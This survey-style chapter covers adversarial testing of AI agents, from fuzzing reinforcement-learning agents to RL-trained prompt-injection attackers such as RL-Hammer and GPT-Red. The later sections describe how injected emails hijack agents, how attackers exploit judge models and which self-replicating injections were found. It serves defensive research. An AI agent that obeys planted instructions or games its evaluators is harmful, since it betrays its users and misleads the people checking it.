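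A fuzzer tests an agent trained by reinforcement learning by changing its input, the starting situation, such as the positions of all the cars on a street, and then letting the agent act. Fuzzing doesn't require training a second agent, so a typical test takes 12 hours on one machine, whereas training the cyclic adversary that beat KataGo took years of processor time.

But a fuzzer can't plan a long attack. The ring attack on KataGo takes about a hundred moves to prepare, and a fuzzer that altered a few stones in an opening position would get no sign that it was getting closer. It could start from a position with a nearly complete ring, but only if someone already knew that rings were a problem. Fuzzing is better suited to failures that follow fairly directly from the starting state, such as a walking robot tripping over a particular sequence of obstacles.

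### How MDPFuzz works

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) introduced the first black-box fuzzer for reinforcement learning agents. The fuzzer observes the states the agent passes through and the total reward, but nothing inside the network.

MDPFuzz changes only the starting state, because cars that suddenly moved halfway through a run would make the test unrealistic. It counts only crashes, such as collisions and falls, as failures. Many tests of image classifiers treat inconsistent outputs as errors, but an agent can often recover from a bad decision. The researchers showed this by forcing a simulated car to steer fully left or right in randomly chosen frames. The car never crashed in 1,000 runs when they did this in 1% of frames, and it crashed in only 11.5% of runs when they did it in half of them.

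The test works as follows:

1. The fuzzer spends two hours running the agent from random starts, which form a pool.
2. It measures how sensitive the agent is to each start, as |*r* − *r*′| / ‖Δ‖. Here *r* is the total reward from that start, *r*′ is the reward after a small change Δ to it, and ‖Δ‖ is the size of the change.
3. It picks a start from the pool, favouring sensitive ones, changes it slightly and runs the agent.
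4. If the agent crashes, the fuzzer records the start. Otherwise, it adds the changed start to the pool if the reward was lower than before or if the sequence of states was new.
5. It returns to step 3 until time runs out.

To decide whether a sequence is new, the fuzzer could compare it with every earlier one, but this took 157 seconds per sequence once there were 3,000 of them. Pang and colleagues instead fit a probability model to the earlier sequences. They assume that each state depends only on the one before, so the density of a whole sequence is

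*p*(*s*₀) · Π *p*(*s*ₜ, *s*ₜ₊₁) / *p*(*s*ₜ).

The model estimates the density of single states and of pairs of consecutive states, each as a sum of bell-shaped curves. The model scores a sequence in a quarter of a second, however many came before. A sequence with a density below 0.01 counts as new.

In 12 hours, MDPFuzz found an average of 81 to 162 crashes in each of five systems. One was a neural-network version of ACAS Xu, a relative of the collision avoidance system ACAS X. The researchers labelled the frames leading up to its crashes with the correct actions and retrained the network on them. A second 12-hour test found 29 crashes, compared with 139 before retraining, and the network did as well as before from ordinary starting states.

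Pang and colleagues also reported that MDPFuzz found more crashes with the novelty model than without it. On ACAS Xu, the version without it found hardly any crashes after the first four hours, while the full version found 37 more in the remaining eight.

### The replication

Mazouni and Gotlieb (2024), in *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)*, found serious bugs in the original MDPFuzz code. In a game where several agents move to landmarks, the program stored a reference to each starting state instead of a copy. The state changed as the game ran, so the fuzzer ended up altering final states instead of starting states. The code also included the version without the novelty model for only one system, and that version still computed the novelty scores and then ignored them, which wasted much of its time.

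With the bugs fixed, the simpler fuzzer found more failures than the full one in three of the four systems the replicators tested. They then rewrote both fuzzers from scratch and ran 5,000 tests with each on seven systems. The simpler fuzzer found at least as many failures in all seven, including 175% more on ACAS Xu and 33% more in the driving simulator CARLA. Since both fuzzers ran the same number of tests, the novelty model must have guided the search poorly. It also more than doubled the running time on every system except CARLA, where the simulation itself is very slow.

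Mazouni and Gotlieb noticed that most novelty scores were either close to zero or very large. This is likely because the formula multiplies one factor per step. A hundred factors of 0.9 give about 0.00003, and a hundred factors of 1.1 give about 14,000, so small errors in the model can determine whether a sequence counts as new. Raising the threshold from 0.01 to 1 made little difference, and none of 20 combinations of the other settings made the novelty model worth using.

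Both fuzzers beat random testing in six of the seven systems. They tied with it on a simulated lunar lander, the hardest system to test, which failed from only about 0.5% of starting states. The lander's failures were concentrated in certain regions, which should have helped a fuzzer that builds on its earlier finds, so the tie suggests that fuzzers may be less useful for testing reliable agents.

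The original code also had a separate copy of the fuzzer built into each system, which made it hard to test anything else. *Gimitest* (Gross, Mazouni and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source tool that keeps the test method and the simulator separate. Most simulators for reinforcement learning have a "reset" function that starts a run and a "step" function that carries out an action. Gimitest wraps both, so a tester's code can set the starting situation, add noise to what the agent observes, and log every run. The same code can be adapted to other simulators, including those with several agents.

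Gimitest also supports metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the right action. The tester states how the agent's behaviour should change when the situation changes. For example, a lander should use more thrust under stronger gravity, and if it doesn't, it probably has a fault. The tool can also use the language model GPT-4 to find parameters such as gravity in a simulator's source code and write tests that vary them. Gimitest runs whatever search method the tester supplies, so the number of failures it finds depends on that method.

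### Five fuzzers against random testing

By 2026 there were many competing methods, and their inventors had often tested them on different systems and left out random testing. Kang, You and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, ran five fuzzers and random testing on the same three agents for 12 hours each. They used an updated MDPFuzz because of the replication's findings. The other four work differently:

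- CureFuzz trains one network to predict the outputs of another. The prediction is poor for unfamiliar situations, so a large error marks a situation as new.
- G-Model uses a diffusion model that has learned what normal situations look like and then generates unusual ones.
- SeqDivFuzz stops a run early if it resembles previous runs.
- QDFuzz looks for failures that differ from one another, using quality-diversity search.

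The table shows the average number of distinct crashes over five runs. The last column shows how many groups a clustering program sorted the CARLA crashes into, based on the car's behaviour.

| Method | Mountain Car | Bipedal Walker | CARLA | Kinds of crash in CARLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 5,731 | 8,026 | 157 | 6.2 |
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 11,945 | 291 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1,000 | 140 | 7.4 |
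| G-Model | 1,210 | 1,050 | 188 | 10.4 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 97 | 77 | 8.4 |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 7,330 | 195 | 4.2 |

MDPFuzz found the most crashes in all three tasks, mainly because it is fast. Random testing came second on the two simpler tasks for the same reason. In Mountain Car, where an underpowered car has to rock its way out of a valley, it ran about seven times as many tests as CureFuzz.

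MDPFuzz's choice of starting states also helped, but only moderately. In CARLA, 15% of its tests ended in a crash, compared with 7% of random tests. Uesato and colleagues' failure predictor improved far more on random testing, but it was tested on a humanoid that hardly ever fell. The agents Kang and colleagues tested failed in 1.1% to 7.2% of random runs, which left much less room for a search to improve on random testing. Their ranking may not hold for agents that hardly ever fail.

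Any fuzzer may produce a start from which no agent could complete the task. Pang and colleagues had mostly relied on the simulators' own checks to rule out such starts. Kang and colleagues counted a crash only if a second, independently trained agent could complete the task from the same start. This discards real faults that both agents share, but every remaining crash was avoidable.

### Whether the crashes help with repairs

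Kang and colleagues retrained the walking robot separately on the crashes found by each of the six methods, then ran all six on each retrained version. On the version trained on QDFuzz's crashes, QDFuzz found 42% fewer crashes than before, but MDPFuzz found 31% more. As with KataGo, rerunning only the original test would have made the repair look successful.

SeqDivFuzz had found the fewest crashes, 85 in the run used for the repair, but they were the most useful for repairing the robot. Training on them reduced the number of crashes that each method found afterwards by between 2% and 80%. The researchers think this is because SeqDivFuzz discards near-duplicates. However, the repaired robot failed 1.6% of a separate set of 1,000 random tests, the same rate as before the repair. Most of these failures were in tests that the original robot had passed. The set is too small to detect a modest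 improvement, but the new failures are a reason for developers to also rerun tests that the agent used to pass.

The crashes can also be used to train a warning system. A program trained on crashes from one method could usually recognise crashes from another with over 95% accuracy. However, it relied on the last 25 steps before the robot fell, so the warning might come too late to prevent the fall.

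### Testing the hardest situations first

Fuzzers like MDPFuzz search for starting states that lower the agent's reward, but this works poorly when the agent is very good. *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Meng and Zheng, 2026) gives the example of Cart Pole, in which the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Every successful run earns the same reward, so the fuzzer can't use reward to distinguish a comfortable success from a narrow one.

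The method uses what people already know about the task. For example, a lander that arrives faster is harder to control, and a street with more cars is harder to drive on. For each feature of the starting situation, the tester names the value that should be hardest and says how confident they are. The program tests near these values first, then spreads its remaining tests as evenly as possible, because an agent can succeed at a hard task and fail at an easier one.

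The program spreads out its tests by looking for the largest gap between earlier ones. Suppose a feature ranges from 0 to 1 and the program has tested 0, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.7. It tests 1 next, because that value is farthest from any earlier test, at a distance of 0.3. It then tests 0.5, which is 0.2 from its nearest neighbours. Finding the largest gap across many features at once is computationally very hard, so the program handles them one at a time. After choosing a value for one feature, it keeps only the earlier tests with similar values for that feature and uses those to find the largest gap in the next.

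Lin and colleagues report that this took less than half the effort of random testing to find the first failure. The method needs no access to the network and no reward signal, so it is a sensible first test for a strong agent. It is less likely to find a weakness like KataGo's, because few people would have listed large rings among the hardest positions in Go.

Other tools learn where failures are likely. STARLA trains a model to predict which runs will fail and uses the predictions to guide a genetic algorithm, which combines and mutates the most promising runs. Indago searches for starting situations from which the agent can't complete its task.

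### Failures in teams of agents

A team of agents can fail even when each agent acts sensibly by its own estimates. In *Testing for Coordination Failures in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gross, Betten and Spieker (2026) look for such failures by comparing those estimates. Each agent they test has a network that estimates the future reward for every action it could take. Because the agents share their rewards, their estimates should roughly agree. If one agent's estimate is 100 and another's is 20, at least one of them is wrong.

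Let *Q*ᵢ be agent *i*'s estimate for its best action in the starting state *s*. The disagreement is

*D*(*s*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ − *Q*ⱼ|, summed over all pairs of agents.

The tester calculates *D* for 25 random starts and sets a threshold that about one start in ten exceeds. The program then runs the simulation only from starts above the threshold.

In one game, a speaker that can't move has to direct a listener to the right landmark. The researchers counted a run as a failure if its reward was as low as in the worst 5% of random runs. When each agent had its own network, 11% of the runs generated by a genetic algorithm alone were failures, and adding the disagreement filter raised this to 23%. The filtered search found fewer failures in total, 1,008 against 2,691, because it ran less than a fifth as many simulations. The filter is therefore mainly useful when each simulation takes a lot of computing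 time.

The filter fails when the agents' estimates are bad or the starting position has little effect on reward. With partly trained agents that shared a network, it sometimes selected starting positions that were safer than random ones. In a game about fighting zombies, the starting positions explained only 0.4% of the variation in reward, and the filter made no difference. It also can't detect a disagreement that develops later in a run.

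Wang and Xie (2026), in *FairTest*, search for runs in which a team's rewards are very unequal, for example because one robot does nothing while the others do all the work. They measure equality with Jain's fairness index,

(Σ *x*ᵢ)² / (*N* · Σ *x*ᵢ²),

where *x*ᵢ is agent *i*'s total reward and *N* is the number of agents. The index is 1 if all agents receive the same. If three agents receive 5, 5 and 0, it is 100/(3 × 50), or about 0.67, which is the level at which the researchers count a failure in a game about collecting food.

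FairTest uses a genetic algorithm and a model that predicts which runs will be unfair. In a game where three predators chase one prey, it found about 4,500 unfair runs, compared with about 880 for random testing. Without the step that selects promising candidates, it found only about 1,050. But the comparison with other methods may not be fair, because FairTest must have counted some runs outside its budget. It reported 20,592 failures in the food game, where the budget was 18,000 runs.

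STARLA found fewer unfair runs than random testing in all six of Wang and Xie's comparisons. Its designers built it to find faults in single agents, so this is weak evidence against its normal use, but it shows that a guided search can do worse than random testing when applied to a different kind of failure.

### What coverage could mean for a neural network

In ordinary software, coverage is the share of the code that the tests have run, and testers look next at the parts with low coverage. Code coverage is useless for a neural network, because a single input runs practically all of the code. Researchers therefore proposed neuron coverage, the share of the network's units that at least one test has strongly activated.

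Pang and colleagues give several reasons why neuron coverage, which measures how many of a network's units the tests have activated, doesn't suit agents. It rates inputs one at a time, while an agent's failure develops over a sequence of any length. It also requires access to the network's internals. The activations do contain useful information, since crashes in all five of their systems produced different patterns from normal runs. But the number of units activated gives little indication of whether the tests have produced those patterns.

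Most tools for agents measure how varied the situations or the agent's behaviour have been. So far, none of these measures reliably predicts how many failures a test will find. In the replication, MDPFuzz found fewer failures with its novelty model than without it. In the 2026 comparison, MDPFuzz found the most crashes in CARLA but the fewest kinds, while SeqDivFuzz found few crashes of many kinds. Wang and Xie divided the possible states into a grid and counted the cells that the failing runs passed through. In one game, FairTest found 1,055 failures that covered 44% of the cells, while a competing method found 736 that covered 53%.

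The measures also rank the tools differently. For the walking robot, SeqDivFuzz's crashes came from eight groups of starting situations but included only two kinds of fall, while QDFuzz's came from two groups and included about 16 kinds. A tester who reports "high coverage" therefore has to say what the tests covered. Even the number of kinds is uncertain, because it depends on how the clustering program draws its boundaries.

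### Keeping the worst failure of each kind

A fuzzer that keeps whatever lowers the reward tends to find the same failure repeatedly. Quality-diversity search prevents this by making variety part of the goal. The tester divides the possible situations or behaviours into cells, and the program keeps only the worst failure it has found for each cell. *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the method that Kang and colleagues call QDFuzz, suggests that the variety of the failures can serve as a measure of coverage.

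*Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (2024) applies this to football. Its method, MADRID, tested TiZero, a program that controls all eleven players on a simulated team and learned partly by self-play. MADRID divides the pitch into 160 cells according to the ball's position and keeps a separate set of cells for each of several reference policies, which are other programs that can play the game.

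In each round, MADRID takes a stored situation and changes it slightly, for instance by moving the ball or some players. It then estimates TiZero's regret, which is how much better the reference policy would have done from there. The new situation replaces the one in the matching cell if its regret is higher. A serious mistake near one goal therefore can't replace a smaller one in midfield. This produces a map of the pitch showing where TiZero plays badly, with an example for each area, some of which involve the offside rule.

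Regret also helps separate mistakes from impossible situations. If TiZero concedes a goal no team could have prevented, the reference policy concedes it too, so the regret is low. A reference policy can be weaker than TiZero overall and still reveal a mistake if it does better in that situation. MADRID will miss mistakes that all the reference policies also make.

Unlike the other measures, the 160 cells give the tester a fixed list of places to check. But the list's usefulness depends on the feature used to define the cells. If TiZero's mistakes depend more on how the defenders line up than on where the ball is, two different failures could fall in the same cell, and MADRID would keep only one. Choosing the features takes some knowledge of the game, but the method isn't limited to games. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* also uses quality-diversity search to find prompts that make language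 models misbehave.

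## Trained attackers for testing language models

Fuzzers can recognise a crash or a fall by a simple rule. When a system writes text, people may disagree about whether an answer counts as a failure, but the rules of chess determine whether a move is legal. In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) used those rules to test 24 networks that had learned chess only from written lists of moves.

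### Forcing an illegal chess move

The networks have the same design as GPT-2, an early language model, and each has 86 million weights. They predict the next move from the moves so far, much as a language model predicts the next word. Balogh and Jelasity call a network sound if it predicts a legal move after every legal sequence of moves.

The adversary plays white and makes only legal moves. On each turn, it chooses the legal move *a* with the highest value of

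max *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*), taken over all illegal replies *b*,

where *s* is the game so far and *M*(*b* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that the network gives to the reply *b*. If the likeliest illegal reply has a probability of 2% after one move and 30% after another, the adversary plays the second. It wins as soon as the network's preferred reply is illegal. The adversary needs gray-box access to read these probabilities, but it needs no training.

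In ordinary games, the networks trained on the largest datasets chose a legal move 99.75% to 99.98% of the time. Yet none of the 24 networks was sound, and against most of them the adversary won nearly every game. One network, trained on ten million games of random moves, made an illegal move in 17% of games when white played the moves the network predicted, in 67% when white moved at random, and in 97% against the adversary. Another adversary, which always played the move the network rated least likely, did only about as well as random play, so strange moves alone did not explain the first adversary's success, as in the humanoid games.

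Networks trained on 16 million human games seemed much sounder. Against one of them, the adversary won just under 39% of games that began with ten moves from the training data, but 86% of games that began with 60 random legal moves. Balogh and Jelasity think the network looked sound because it predicts good moves, which keep the game close to ones it has seen. Many of the networks also became unreliable as soon as a game passed 150 moves, the limit in the training data. A tester should therefore start some runs from unfamiliar positions and let some run longer than any training example.

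These networks are tiny by current standards, so the percentages say little about commercial language models.

### Attacker, target and judge

Few tasks for language models have rules as clear as those of chess. Testers therefore often use two more language models, an attacker that writes the inputs and a judge that decides whether the system under test has failed. Security researchers call this automated red-teaming.

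Most of the recent work concerns prompt injection. An AI agent that handles somebody's email or browses the web reads text written by strangers, some of which may contain instructions meant for the agent. If the agent obeys them, a stranger can make it send private files or move money. The attacker works under much the same limits as an adversarial policy, because it can't change the user's request or the agent's weights. In a jailbreak, the user is the attacker and tries to get the model to help with something harmful. A model can stop a jailbreak by refusing, but an agent that encounters a prompt injection should ignore the planted instructions and still finish the user's task.

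One round of training works as follows:

1. The tester gives the attacker a goal, such as making the agent send a file to an outsider, and a place to put its text, such as the body of an email.
2. The attacker writes several candidate texts.
3. The agent carries out the user's task once with each candidate in place.
4. A judge model or a fixed program decides whether the agent did what the attacker wanted.
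5. Reinforcement learning makes the successful candidates more likely and the others less likely.

A common training method scores each candidate against the others in its group:

*A* = (*r* − μ)/σ,

where *r* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one of six candidates succeeds, it scores about 2.2 and the others about −0.4, so the attacker moves strongly towards whatever worked.

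If all six attempts fail, their scores all equal the mean and the attacker learns nothing. Adversaries in chess and Go had the same problem. In *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) get around it by training their attacker, RL-Hammer, against a defended and an undefended model at the same time.

The attacker also learns nothing if all six succeed, even if they all use the same trick. If a familiar trick works 80% of the time and an untried one works 10%, an attacker that tries the new one earns an eighth as much reward on average, so training discourages trying it. A developer who wants a list of different weaknesses will instead get the same one many times.

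Learned attacks can be very effective. In *David vs. Goliath*, Kachman (2026) trained an attacker that has no tools and can only talk to an agent that does. On difficult tasks it had not trained on, it got the agent to misuse its tools 67.0% of the time, compared with 1.7% for the baseline. The attacks also worked on models it had not trained against, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, where they succeeded 56.0% of the time. But they tended to converge on short, instruction-like patterns instead of persuasion over several turns.

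### Rewarding variety

Perez and colleagues pioneered reinforcement learning for this kind of red-teaming in 2022, according to *DiveR-CT* (2024). Hong and colleagues later added a novelty reward, which is higher for text that differs from what the attacker wrote before. *DiveR-CT* reports that such rewards encourage variety at first but lose their effect as training goes on.

Whether novelty rewards work also depends on how the tester measures difference. Wen and colleagues rewarded RL-Hammer for varied wording, but found it could earn the reward by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text while using the same trick.

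Another remedy is to vary the goals. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, generate a large set of instructions, each with its own criteria for success. They give the attacker one of these instructions and use its criteria as the reward, so an attack that achieves some other goal gets no reward. The attacker could still use one trick for every goal, so they also reward variety in the style of attack. They measure this variety with embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning (*AutoPI*, 2026).

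Rainbow Teaming, a method from the thesis *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds*, builds an archive of prompts instead of training an attacker. It uses quality-diversity search to fill the archive, whose cells are defined by features such as the type of harm and the style of attack. A language model rewrites stored prompts, and a judge decides whether each new version should replace the one in its cell. According to the thesis, the method helped evaluate and improve the safety of Meta's Llama 3 models.

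### A larger haul and a weaker defence

Developers often train models on successful attacks, hoping the models will learn to resist them. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an attacker that finds more successful attacks also produces better training data. They ran RL-Hammer and a newer attacker, PISmith, against two small open models on 560 practice tasks. They then used two methods to retrain each model on each attacker's successful attacks. In fine-tuning, the model learns to copy the actions it took when no attack was present. In reinforcement learning, it earns a reward for finishing the user's task without obeying the attacker.

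The researchers tested the retrained agents on 40 tasks from a separate benchmark, using three attack methods that were not used in training. The table shows the share of tasks in which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the agent. The last column is for a new attacker that He and colleagues designed.

| Model and retraining method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | New attacker's attacks |
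|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 5.0% |

Against Qwen, PISmith succeeded on 69% of the practice tasks and collected 7,132 attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and collected 4,282. Yet in three of the four comparisons, the agent trained on PISmith's attacks was easier to hijack than the one trained on RL-Hammer's.

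Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, notes that the test was small. The first row compares 19 hijacked tasks with 11, but the other three rows differ by only one or two tasks, which could easily be chance. For Llama, the two collections were also nearly the same size. The experiment is good evidence that a larger collection doesn't guarantee a better defence, but weak evidence that it usually produces a worse one. It also compares retrained agents only with each other, so it doesn't show that retraining made an agent easier to hijack than before.

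He and colleagues suspected that the extra attacks were mostly repeats. To check, they had a language model describe how each successful attack redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. They reduced these descriptions to 32 recurring techniques. Another language model then rated from 0 to 1 how well the techniques in a collection explained attacks from an unrelated source.

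If an attacker keeps finding new techniques, this score should rise as its collection of successful attacks grows. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 for Qwen and 0.35 for Llama. PISmith's score stayed flat or fell after the second of nine measurements, although it was still adding successful attacks.

The new attacker receives an extra reward for techniques that are not yet in its collection:

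*r* = success × (1 − *E*),

where success is 1 or 0 and *E* is the score for how well the known techniques explain the attack. A successful attack that the list fully explains earns nothing extra, while one with *E* = 0.25 earns 0.75. A failed attack earns nothing however original it is, so the attacker can't collect the reward by writing nonsense. The researchers update the list every 25 training steps and keep the old techniques on it, which stops the attacker from returning to them later.

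This attacker's score reached about 0.60 for Qwen and 0.77 for Llama, and its attacks produced the most robust agent in every row of the table. But it also collected more attacks than either of the other attackers, and its training differed in other ways. The researchers acknowledge they have not shown that lack of variety is the only cause of the difference.

### Agents that give up

Fine-tuning made Llama much worse at ordinary tasks. With no attack present, it completed 40% of them before retraining, but only 15% or 16% after fine-tuning on the attacks from RL-Hammer or PISmith. An agent that abandons its task can't be hijacked, which makes fine-tuning look better than reinforcement learning in the table. A test that counts only successful attacks would score this damage as an improvement.

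He and colleagues therefore designed a different way to retrain the agent. Before acting, the agent checks whether the text it has just read tries to redirect it and whether each planned action serves the user's request. During training, the researchers also compare how likely each word of the agent's output would be under an instruction to ignore the planted text and under an instruction to obey it. This comparison shows which words to encourage, whereas a single score for the whole run can't distinguish an agent that gave up from one that was hijacked. The retrained Qwen model completed 65% of ordinary tasks, up from 62% before retraining.

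The researchers then attacked the retrained agents with programs that rewrote the attack text up to about 250 times per task. On OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the most vulnerable of the three models tested, the strongest attack's success rate fell from 92.5% to 10%. That is a large improvement, especially as the researchers had chosen 40 tasks in which simple attacks had already worked on Qwen. However, these programs used a small model to write the attacks, and nobody trained a new attacker against the repaired agents. New adversaries repeatedly beat the repaired versions of KataGo, and He and colleagues say a single round of attack and retraining can't reveal weaknesses that exist only in the retrained agent.

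### How developers use trained attackers

He and colleagues describe automated attacks followed by retraining as common practice in industry. They cite Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) and work at OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft as examples. OpenAI has published the most detail about its trained attackers.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (December 2025) describes an attacker trained to test the agent in its Atlas web browser, which can click, type and send messages on a user's behalf. The attacker tries out a planted text in a simulator, which returns all of the agent's actions and its private reasoning. The attacker can then revise the text several times before submitting a final version. Real attackers outside the company can't see this reasoning, which gives OpenAI's attacker an advantage over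 them.

In one case, the attacker put an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI says some attacks lasted tens or hundreds of steps, and that the attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

The product was already in use, so OpenAI retrained the agent on the new attacks, strengthened the safeguards around it and sent the update to all users. OpenAI also feeds attacks by real outsiders into the same process. It gave no success rates from before or after the update, so readers can't judge how much the update helped. The company expects prompt injection will probably never be fully solved.

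*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, July 2026) describes a much larger version. OpenAI trained its model GPT-5.5 as an attacker, using about as much computation as it spends on reinforcement learning for a main GPT-5 model. According to OpenAI's announcement of *GPT-Red* (2026), one reason for using this much computation was that its latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests.

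The attacker and the models it attacks train at the same time. The attacker may change only one search result, email or similar item, or a few unimportant files, and it earns nothing for an attack that breaks these limits. The defending models earn a reward for resisting the attack and completing their task. As these models learn to resist one kind of attack, the attacker has to find another.

In early experiments with a single defending model, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. Wallace and colleagues therefore used many defenders with different strengths. In one test with nine defenders, attacks that worked on one often failed on the others, which suggests that the attacker had learned to target each model's weaknesses. This method doesn't need a measure of variety that the attacker could exploit, but it requires a collection of models that fail in different ways, so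 a developer with only one model couldn't use it.

Since GPT-5.2, OpenAI has trained its models on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, and it used GPT-Red itself to train GPT-5.6. In the team's simulation of a public prompt injection contest, GPT-Red's success rate against GPT-5.6 was below 4%, lower than against any earlier model tested. The team also trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half of a set of attacks and tested it on the stronger half. In this and other tests with attacks or tasks held back from training, GPT-5.6 resisted from just over 50% to 89% of attacks, depending on the test.

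The simulated contest is a stricter test than replaying stored attacks, because GPT-Red could adapt to the model it was attacking. But GPT-Red had not trained against the finished GPT-5.6, which had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. The KataGo results suggest that an attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might do considerably better. OpenAI plans to keep training new attackers against its newer models.

GPT-Red has since found new kinds of failure. Cross (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections*, reports that OpenAI disclosed in September that GPT-Red had found planted texts that spread like a computer worm. Simulated agents that read such a text copied it into their emails and files, where other agents could read it. OpenAI saw no effects outside the simulation and plans to train future models against this behaviour.

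### Mistakes by the judge

When successful attacks are rare, even an accurate judge can produce mostly false alarms. If 10 of 1,000 attacks succeed, and the judge recognises 9 of them but wrongly reports 2% of the failed attacks as successes, it will report about 29 successes, of which 20 are false. Wallace and colleagues met an extreme case when they reran human contestants' attacks on GPT-5.6. The grading recorded only one success, and a person who inspected it found that the agent had not failed.

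Training an attacker makes this worse, because the attacker is rewarded based on the judge's verdict and will learn to cause the judge's mistakes. Fixed checking programs have the same weakness. In one of OpenAI's tests, the instructions prohibited emojis and other symbols. An attacker learned to ask for an answer in Chinese, which the program counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say that their attackers commonly exploit such ambiguities, much as the "gift" adversary learned to exploit the move limit in Go.

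Jailbreaks are harder to judge because the harm is in the content of the answer. OpenAI's judge scores how close an answer comes to the most harmful one possible. An attacker could get a high score by supplying harmful text and asking the model to translate it, even though the answer would contain no new information, so the researchers reject such attacks. They also reject conversations that no real user would plausibly have.

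Testers can avoid many of these problems by defining failure as an action that software can check. Kachman and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if a fixed checker found that the agent had used a tool in a prohibited way. They also used a judge model to estimate how close each failed attempt had come to succeeding, which helped the attacking programs choose what to try next. If the judge was wrong, the search became less efficient but didn't produce false successes. Their measure of new techniques is less certain, because it relies on a language model's ratings that nobody has compared with human ones.

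A judge can also miss real failures. These are harder to notice because testers tend to look at the attacks the judge flags, not the thousands it doesn't. Checking a random sample of the unflagged attacks by hand would give a rough estimate of how many failures the judge misses.

### The software around the models

An attacker's success also depends on its harness, the software that lets a model use tools and try again. In the contest scenarios, GPT-5.5 did about as well as human red-teamers when it could write only one attack. It did much better with a harness that let it try attacks on the agent first. In another OpenAI experiment, an attacker that revised its text after each result succeeded more often than one that made the same number of independent attempts.

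*AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports research by the security company Lasso, which found that the harness can affect the results as much as the model does. Testers therefore have to give two attackers the same harness to compare them fairly. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-Red the same harness for ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent. Both made similar progress on the easy tasks, but only GPT-Red kept progressing on the harder ones.

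The number of attempts matters for the same reason. He and colleagues tested a version of the model Qwen3.6-27B that other researchers had trained to resist prompt injection. Prewritten attacks succeeded against it only 0.5% of the time on average. A program that could revise its attack up to 248 times per task succeeded on 12 of the 40 selected tasks. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the team had selected tasks known to be vulnerable. But a developer who reported only the 0.5% would mislead readers about how well the model resists a persistent attacker. Repeated attempts also take a lot of computation. Running both of the team's search programs on the full set of 420 tasks could have required 209,160 runs of the agent for each defence, so the team selected 40.

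Agents usually run with protective software. One filter, PromptGuard, discards any incoming text that looks suspicious. With this filter, one type of attack on Qwen3-4B almost never succeeded. However, the filter also discarded information the agent needed, and the share of user tasks the agent completed under attack fell from 32% to 16%.

OpenAI left such protections out when it measured GPT-Red's success rates in the contest scenarios, so the rates are higher than a real attacker would achieve against the finished product. Leaving them out is reasonable for finding weaknesses in the model, but a developer has to test the whole system to know how safe the product is.

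Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-Red on an AI agent that ran a vending machine in OpenAI's office. The agent, built by Andon Labs, set prices and talked to customers on Slack. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order.

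## Fitting adversarial tests into a release process

To catch failures before release, a developer has to decide which tests to run on each new version and which results should stop it from shipping. Software teams already automate much of this. Whenever somebody changes a program, a build system assembles a new version, called a build, and runs tests on it. For a trained model, a new build might contain new weights, a new prompt or a new safety filter.

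OWASP, a foundation that publishes guidance on software security, has set out a method for testing generative AI. OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) divides the work into eight phases, which begin with planning and end with reporting and remediation. KataGo shows why a developer shouldn't stop at remediation, since new adversaries kept beating the repaired versions. Separate tools and studies support the parts of a longer process:

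1. Rerun the situations in which earlier versions failed.
2. Test the new version and the last release against the same opponents, and compare their failure rates.
3. Search for new failures, or train a new adversary against the new version, with a budget fixed in advance.
4. Group the failures that have the same cause, repair the model, and repeat the earlier steps.
5. Before release, test the model with an adversary that nobody has used for training or repair.

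### What to run on every build

Replaying a stored failure takes little computing time, but a single replay may not be enough. If the old version failed from a certain position 20% of the time, the tester needs 14 runs for a 95% chance of seeing the failure again. A recorded list of the adversary's moves may also stop working just because the new version replies differently early on and the game takes another course. The tester should therefore store positions from shortly before each failure, as well as the adversary that produced them.

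The other steps vary widely in cost. These suggestions use the costs from the earlier experiments:

| Step | Typical cost | When to run it |
|---|---|---|
| Replay stored failures | A few hundred short runs | Every build |
| Compare with the last release | Hundreds to thousands of runs per version | Every build if the simulator is fast, otherwise weekly |
| Fuzzing | 12 hours on one machine | Nightly or weekly |
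| Train a small adversary | 8 hours on four processor cores for a simulated humanoid | Weekly |
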